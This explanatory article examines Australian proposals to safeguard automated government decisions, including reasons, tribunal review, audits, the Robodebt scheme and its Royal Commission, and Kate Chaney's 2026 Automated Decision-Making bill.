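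Without neutral experts, few people could use a technical explanation. Farthing and colleagues give the example of a federal regulator's consumer law case against the hotel comparison site Trivago. The judge relied on four computer scientists to explain how the site's algorithm produced recommendations. Ms Tran could not hire four experts for a dispute about her rent.

The Commission also left open what a technical explanation should contain. Respondents suggested including the training data, any tests for bias, results across all applicants, and details of the model and its use. Under Recommendation 7, an expert body would write guidance for government and other organisations on producing both reasons and technical explanations. How much Ms Tran's expert could check would depend heavily on that guidance.

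### A fresh decision by a tribunal

Reasons help Ms Tran only if someone can correct the decision. The Commission wanted agencies to offer internal review by a human, and Recommendation 8 would add a right to merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally by an independent tribunal. The recommendation gives the Administrative Appeals Tribunal as an example, but it works equally well with its successor, the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and is now the largest administrative tribunal in Australia, according to a speech by its president, Kyrou (2026).

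Many decisions that affect people's rights are already subject to merits review, so the law would change only for AI-informed decisions that are not. The Commission allowed for rare exceptions where there is both a demonstrated need for the agency to use automation and an overwhelming public interest against tribunal review, such as national security. Even then, the government should consider another form of review, for example by the Ombudsman. Ombudsman review would be a weaker remedy unless Parliament also gave the Ombudsman power to change decisions.

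The Commonwealth Bank, the Actuaries Institute and the New South Wales information and privacy regulator objected that human intervention can increase the risk of error. This is a reasonable objection to having officials adjust every result, because they may override good results as well as bad ones. It has less force against Recommendation 8, because a tribunal looks only at contested cases and can hear evidence that the model never had, such as Ms Tran's proof of the loan.

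The Commission also recognised that a human reviewer may only appear to be involved. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to understand a system's output is badly placed to correct it. The technical explanation would therefore help the tribunal as well as Ms Tran.

Merits review has two further limits. First, when the law sets the result by formula, as it does for the IAT, a tribunal can correct the inputs but must normally apply the same formula. Second, a win for Ms Tran would not correct the model, which could make the same error about the next applicant who borrows money from her sister. The Allens Hub wanted agencies to use reviews to improve their systems, but Recommendation 8 does not require this.

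A new right would also bring more cases. Boughey reports that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If AI makes it easier both to refuse an application and to write an appeal, tribunals will need more staff or people will wait longer.

### When nobody has made a "decision"

People usually have rights to reasons and review only if there is a "decision". In *Pintarich*, the 2018 case about a computer-generated tax letter, the taxpayer argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive interest. The tax office, whose other communications did not match the letter, denied that anyone had made such a decision. A majority of the court agreed with the tax office, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest.

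Justice Kerr dissented, writing that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

Farthing and colleagues read the case in two ways. In the first, the majority merely confirmed that only people with legal authority can make valid decisions. In the second, the result could be unfair to people who act on an automated message and later learn that the agency does not stand by it.

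Ms Tran avoids this problem because an official considered her application. If the agency later removed the official and let the program send refusals by itself, no human would consider each application. On a broad reading of *Pintarich*, a refusal would then not be a decision under the ADJR Act, and Ms Tran could lose her rights under that Act to both reasons and review.

Courts could avoid this outcome by looking for the mental process earlier. In *Gramar*, a 2011 case in the Supreme Court of South Australia, a nursing home argued that a levy was invalid because a computer had calculated it. Justice Kelly held that the public corporation responsible had effectively set the rate itself, since the computer applied a formula the corporation had adopted. This reasoning suits fixed rules but is harder to apply to a machine learning model, because officials may have approved the model without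 choosing, or even knowing, the rule it applies to Ms Tran.

Section 75(v) of the Constitution, which guarantees judicial review, also provides a backstop because it does not use the word "decision". Farthing and colleagues add that a wholly opaque decision might be unconstitutional if it prevented a court from reviewing it. But a constitutional case is expensive for someone disputing a rent payment.

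Provisions that treat a computer's decision as the decision of a named official solve the problem only for the Acts that contain them. Recommendation 6 would solve it more generally, but only for the right to reasons. Recommendation 8 has no similar clause, and the Commission said only that reform of judicial review "may be necessary in future". The law creating the new right to merits review would also need to define "decision". Otherwise an agency could respond to Ms Tran's appeal by arguing that nobody had made a decision.

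## Robodebt and the attempt to legislate

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2020, used arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The Department of Human Services, which then ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had reported to Centrelink each fortnight. If the two did not match, the department wrote to the recipient to ask for an explanation. If the recipient missed the letter or could not find payslips from years earlier, the program spread the tax office figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated their benefits from that average.

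Suppose Mr Doyle earns $26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. He has no work in the other 13 fortnights, reports this correctly and receives the full benefit. His income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 a fortnight (these rates are illustrative), the program uses this average to calculate that he was overpaid $425 in each fortnight without work. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $5,525, although he owes nothing.

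Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It was least reliable for casual and seasonal workers, who are also more likely to need benefits between jobs. Using averages to calculate debts was unlawful because social security law based these benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. Without proper evidence of a debt, the department in effect required people to prove that they did not owe money.

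### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former Queensland Chief Justice Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The response also cites evidence of 220,439 reviews before 2017, another 681,292 under a version that began in early 2017, and 247,459 under a third version from October 2018. The total is about 1.15 million reviews, though not every review produced a debt. According to Chaney's *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), more than 400,000 people had alleged debts. Litigation over the scheme led to a $1.8 billion settlement.

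About 81% of the reviews came after the beginning of 2017, when the Royal Commission thought the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent. Ministers therefore had a chance to prevent most of the harm after the problem was public. The Commission found that the government instead attacked its critics in the media.

Officials had known of the legal problem since late 2014, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless indicated that the scheme needed no change to the law. In 2018 a private law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging could not support these debts, but the department never had it finalised. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought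 by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had also ruled against the debts. From 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services accepted these rulings for the people concerned and did not appeal, but it kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal would have gone to the second level, where a loss would have been public and much harder for the department to ignore.

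### Which safeguards would have caught the scheme

The Commission's rule against unexplainable decisions would not have prevented Robodebt. An official could have accurately explained the calculation by saying "We divided your annual income by 26," and the debt would still have been unlawful. Robodebt is therefore a poor argument for banning black box systems, although people often cite it in debates about AI.

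Recommendation 6 might have helped more, because a technical explanation would have shown Mr Doyle's lawyer the averaging step and the missing fortnightly evidence. Mr Doyle would have learned from a notice under Recommendation 3 that a program had calculated the debt and how he could challenge it. But both safeguards depend on people having the time and confidence to dispute a government debt, and many recipients simply paid.

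The human rights impact assessment in Recommendation 2 would have been the best chance to stop the scheme before it started. Its fourth test is whether legislation authorises the system, and Robodebt clearly failed it. But the department already had legal advice pointing to the problem and left it out of a Cabinet proposal. It could also have left the advice out of an assessment that it did not have to publish. The department could not have combined the assessment with a statement of compatibility either, because such statements accompany bills and there was no bill.

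The Royal Commission dealt with this weakness more directly. Its recommendations 15.1 to 15.4 would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, attach the legal advice on that question, and disclose whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal practice, agrees with the advice. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists all four as implemented. However, the government accepted the requirement to attach the advice only in principle, because it considered "clear, concise and succinct summaries" more useful to ministers than full copies. The problem in 2015 was a misleading summary, although the government may be right about most proposals. The government also declined to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents, so outsiders will usually be unable to compare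 a summary with the full advice.

Merits review, the subject of Recommendation 8, was already available for these debts and worked as designed. Mr Doyle could have gone to the tribunal and had his $5,525 debt set aside, but the tribunal could not stop the department from raising the same kind of debt against other people. Stopping the scheme required someone to examine the whole system and have the power to act on what they found.

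### An audit of every system

In Recommendation 4, the Commission asked the government to appoint its proposed AI Safety Commissioner, or another expert body, to audit every AI-informed system that federal agencies or their contractors were using or planning, according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. Such an audit could have examined Robodebt while it was still a plan, if the auditors had checked legal authority as well as software.

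The audit would be a major undertaking. The Commission's definition covers fixed rules, tools that only advise officials, and systems run by contractors, so auditors would have to search for calculations that agencies may not think of as AI. Part of the audit would also be out of date by the time it finished. These are good reasons to start with decisions about debts, benefits, visas and care, and to require agencies to report changes afterwards. They are weaker reasons for having no audit, because the government needs a list of its automated systems to know whether they are lawful.

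Nobody appears to have carried out such an audit. The closest is the privacy regulator's check of 23 agencies' websites, which found that only four disclosed using automated decision-making (ADM). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* adds that another nine mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and that none of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on its use. The regulator looked at what agencies disclosed and did not inspect their systems. It also chose agencies that legislation authorises to use ADM, so an agency using it without such authority, as in Robodebt, could fall outside the sample.

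The review showed that 23 agencies were authorised to use ADM, but people sometimes overstate this result. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), which summarises a press report, refers to findings that at least 23 agencies were using it.

Since December 2025, a government-wide policy on AI has required each agency to keep an internal register of its AI uses. Chaney objects that the register is not public and omits tools that use only fixed rules, which make up most of the government's automated decision-making. Robodebt's income averaging would therefore not have been listed. In *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, the privacy regulator, OAIC, suggested a central register that would track systems and any unintended or harmful effects in real time. Keeping a register current would cost less than repeated audits,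 but agencies would be reporting on themselves, so somebody would still need to check the entries.

### Two sets of recommendations

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about ADM. Recommendation 17.1 asks for a consistent legal framework, and 17.2 for a body to monitor and audit automated systems. They overlap with the Commission's proposals from two years earlier:

| Royal Commission (2023) | Closest Commission proposal (2021) | Main difference |
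|---|---|---|
| 17.1: a consistent legal framework | Recommendations 2, 3, 6 and 8 | The Royal Commission asked the government to "consider" reform, and the Commission asked it to legislate |
| 17.1: a clear path to review | Recommendations 3 and 8 | 17.1 does not specify an independent tribunal |
| 17.1: a plain-language account of ADM on departments' websites | Recommendation 3 | Recommendation 3 would notify each affected person |
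| 17.1: business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine | Recommendation 6 | Experts could check a system before anyone had a dispute |
| 17.2: a body to monitor and audit ADM | Recommendation 4 | 17.2 describes continuing oversight, and Recommendation 4 a single audit |

The fourth row matters most for a scheme like Robodebt. Under Recommendation 6, an explanation goes to one person, who may not know an expert able to check it, whereas published rules would let a university or legal centre test the calculation for everyone. However, publication could also help people game a fraud check or expose a supplier's trade secrets.

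Neither Recommendation 17.1 nor 17.2 requires an impact assessment before an agency uses a system, or rules out decisions that nobody can explain. Recommendation 17.2 would have the body look at technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but surprisingly does not mention legality, which was Robodebt's basic defect. It also would not give the body power to suspend a system.

The body would also need access to the facts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, and the Royal Commission found that officials had misled that investigation. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, the government later introduced a bill to let the Ombudsman's investigators access agencies' records remotely, for example with a user account and password. This would make it harder for an agency to choose what investigators see.

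### From acceptance to a promised framework

The Commission's own report had little visible effect on the government. In March 2023, InnovationAus' *National rights law needed to reduce AI risk* noted that the report had never received a government response. In April 2026, the Commission was still asking for its 2021 recommendations to be carried out.

In November 2023, just over four months after the Royal Commission reported, the government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of its recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 was only to "consider" reform, so accepting it did not commit the government to reform. But elsewhere in the same response, the government wrote that it had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM. A year later it listed both 17.1 and 17.2 as "ongoing".

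The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, described the existing practice of adding safeguards to individual Acts. It cited as a good example a 2024 law creating a register of the sender names that appear on text messages. Under this approach, a person's protection depends on which Act the agency is using, so a business disputing its sender name could have better safeguards than someone disputing a welfare debt.

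The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Participants wanted agencies to assess risks before using a system, tell people how much they had relied on it, explain decisions clearly, and allow human correction and review. They thought exemptions should be rare, for purposes such as national security and law enforcement. The Commission had heard much the same views in its own consultation and had already made recommendations based on most of them.

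None of the survey respondents wanted looser rules for ADM than for human decisions, and at least 15 of the 20 gave the top rating to each of seven proposed measures, including notice and a right to review. Twenty volunteers are too few to represent the public. Chaney's survey of her Perth electorate, Curtin, drew 761 responses, and more than 80% expressed discomfort with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. Her respondents were not a random sample either. The differences within her results are more informative. Nearly 85% wanted to know when ADM had affected them, but only about 65% supported publishing details of how each system works.

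In July 2026 the government made a new commitment to "better regulate" ADM in federal agencies and put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, as reported in techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). This was one of five AI safety priorities. In August, Kate Chaney MP complained in *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) that the announcement lacked specifics and legislation. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in September that there was still no government commitment to safeguards. That is too strong given the July commitment, but the government has not committed to any particular safeguard.

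Meanwhile, the government has sought wider powers to automate. Its 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that these include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The bill would resolve the *Pintarich* problem by legally recognising a computer's "state of mind", but it would also let agencies automate the kind of judgement the Commission wanted them to examine most carefully.

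Edward Santow, the former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review. According to commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the bill removes the usual internal review of automated decisions and lets the head of the NDIS agency intervene instead. Participants would lose their legal entitlement to an internal review and depend on the agency head choosing to intervene. In immigration, where a similar override replaces internal review, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances.

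### Chaney's bill beside the Commission's recommendations

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026. It would apply to "significant" automated administrative action by federal bodies. She based the bill on her March policy paper, which defines automated decision-making as any decision that an automated process makes or materially influences, whether the process uses AI or fixed rules. This definition avoids the main difficulty with the Commission's terminology, because no one would have to argue about whether averaging is AI.

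The table draws on a machine-written summary of the bill by the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, with details from Chaney's paper where marked.

| Commission | Chaney's bill | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2: human rights impact assessment | Risk assessment before automation; a ban on unlawful automation; a general ban on automating discretion, with exceptions | Stricter on discretion; human rights are one risk among several (paper) |
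| 3: notice | Notice to people affected by an automated decision | Close match |
| 4: audit | A public register, with review and audit by the Ombudsman | Continuing oversight instead of one audit |
| 5: no unexplainable decisions | A duty to give meaningful explanations | No separate ban, but black box tools "may be unlawful" (paper) |
| 6: reasons and technical explanation | Meaningful explanations; plain reasons, and a technical explanation on request (paper) | Does not depend on an existing right to reasons |
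| 7: expert guidance | No equivalent in the summary | Agencies may have to work out for themselves what "meaningful" requires |
| 8: merits review | Preserves existing avenues of review | Apparently weaker than a new right to a tribunal |

The bill is also clearer about human control. It would require that a human be able to override high-risk systems, whereas the Commission treated human review as one question within an impact assessment. In the paper, high-risk uses include decisions with a major effect on someone's rights, such as cancelling a welfare payment. Low-risk uses, such as calculating a Medicare rebate after a doctor's visit, would need fewer safeguards, an approach similar to Canada's.

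Review is harder to assess. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) promises "a fast, genuine right to review", and the March paper proposed both a quick internal review and external merits review for high-risk decisions. The OPAX summary uses the word "preserve", and preserving avenues of review is not the same as creating one where none exists. The paper also proposed that the external reviewer be able to remake a decision by hand instead of running the same tool again, which goes further than Recommendation 8.

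The bill's ban on unlawful automation would have done little by itself to stop Robodebt, because averaging was already unlawful. The public register and the Ombudsman's audits would have mattered more. If the department had had to publish the averaging rule in 2015, outsiders could have challenged it before the first large wave of letters, and the Ombudsman could have asked for the legal advice during an audit. But the Ombudsman generally cannot order an agency to change a decision, and a determined minister might have waited for a court to rule.

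The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to the press summary on Chaney's website, because it is developing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the department was still consulting so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". In its 2023 response, the government also wanted to keep the speed and savings that automation offers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman agreed in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (Anderson, 2025) that well-designed systems could improve the quality and efficiency of services.

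The government could legislate rules on legal authority, notice and review first, and leave the harder questions about machine learning for later. These rules do not depend on how a model works, and Robodebt did not involve one. There are reasons to take time over the whole framework, which has to suit both a Medicare rebate and a disability support package. The privacy regulator has warned that new risk assessments could duplicate the privacy assessments that agencies must already do. AI is also changing quickly, so detailed rules about models could soon be out of date.

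Without government support, the bill will struggle to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. OPAX lists five other bills under Chaney's name. The House has removed four of them from its agenda, and the fifth is still before Parliament.
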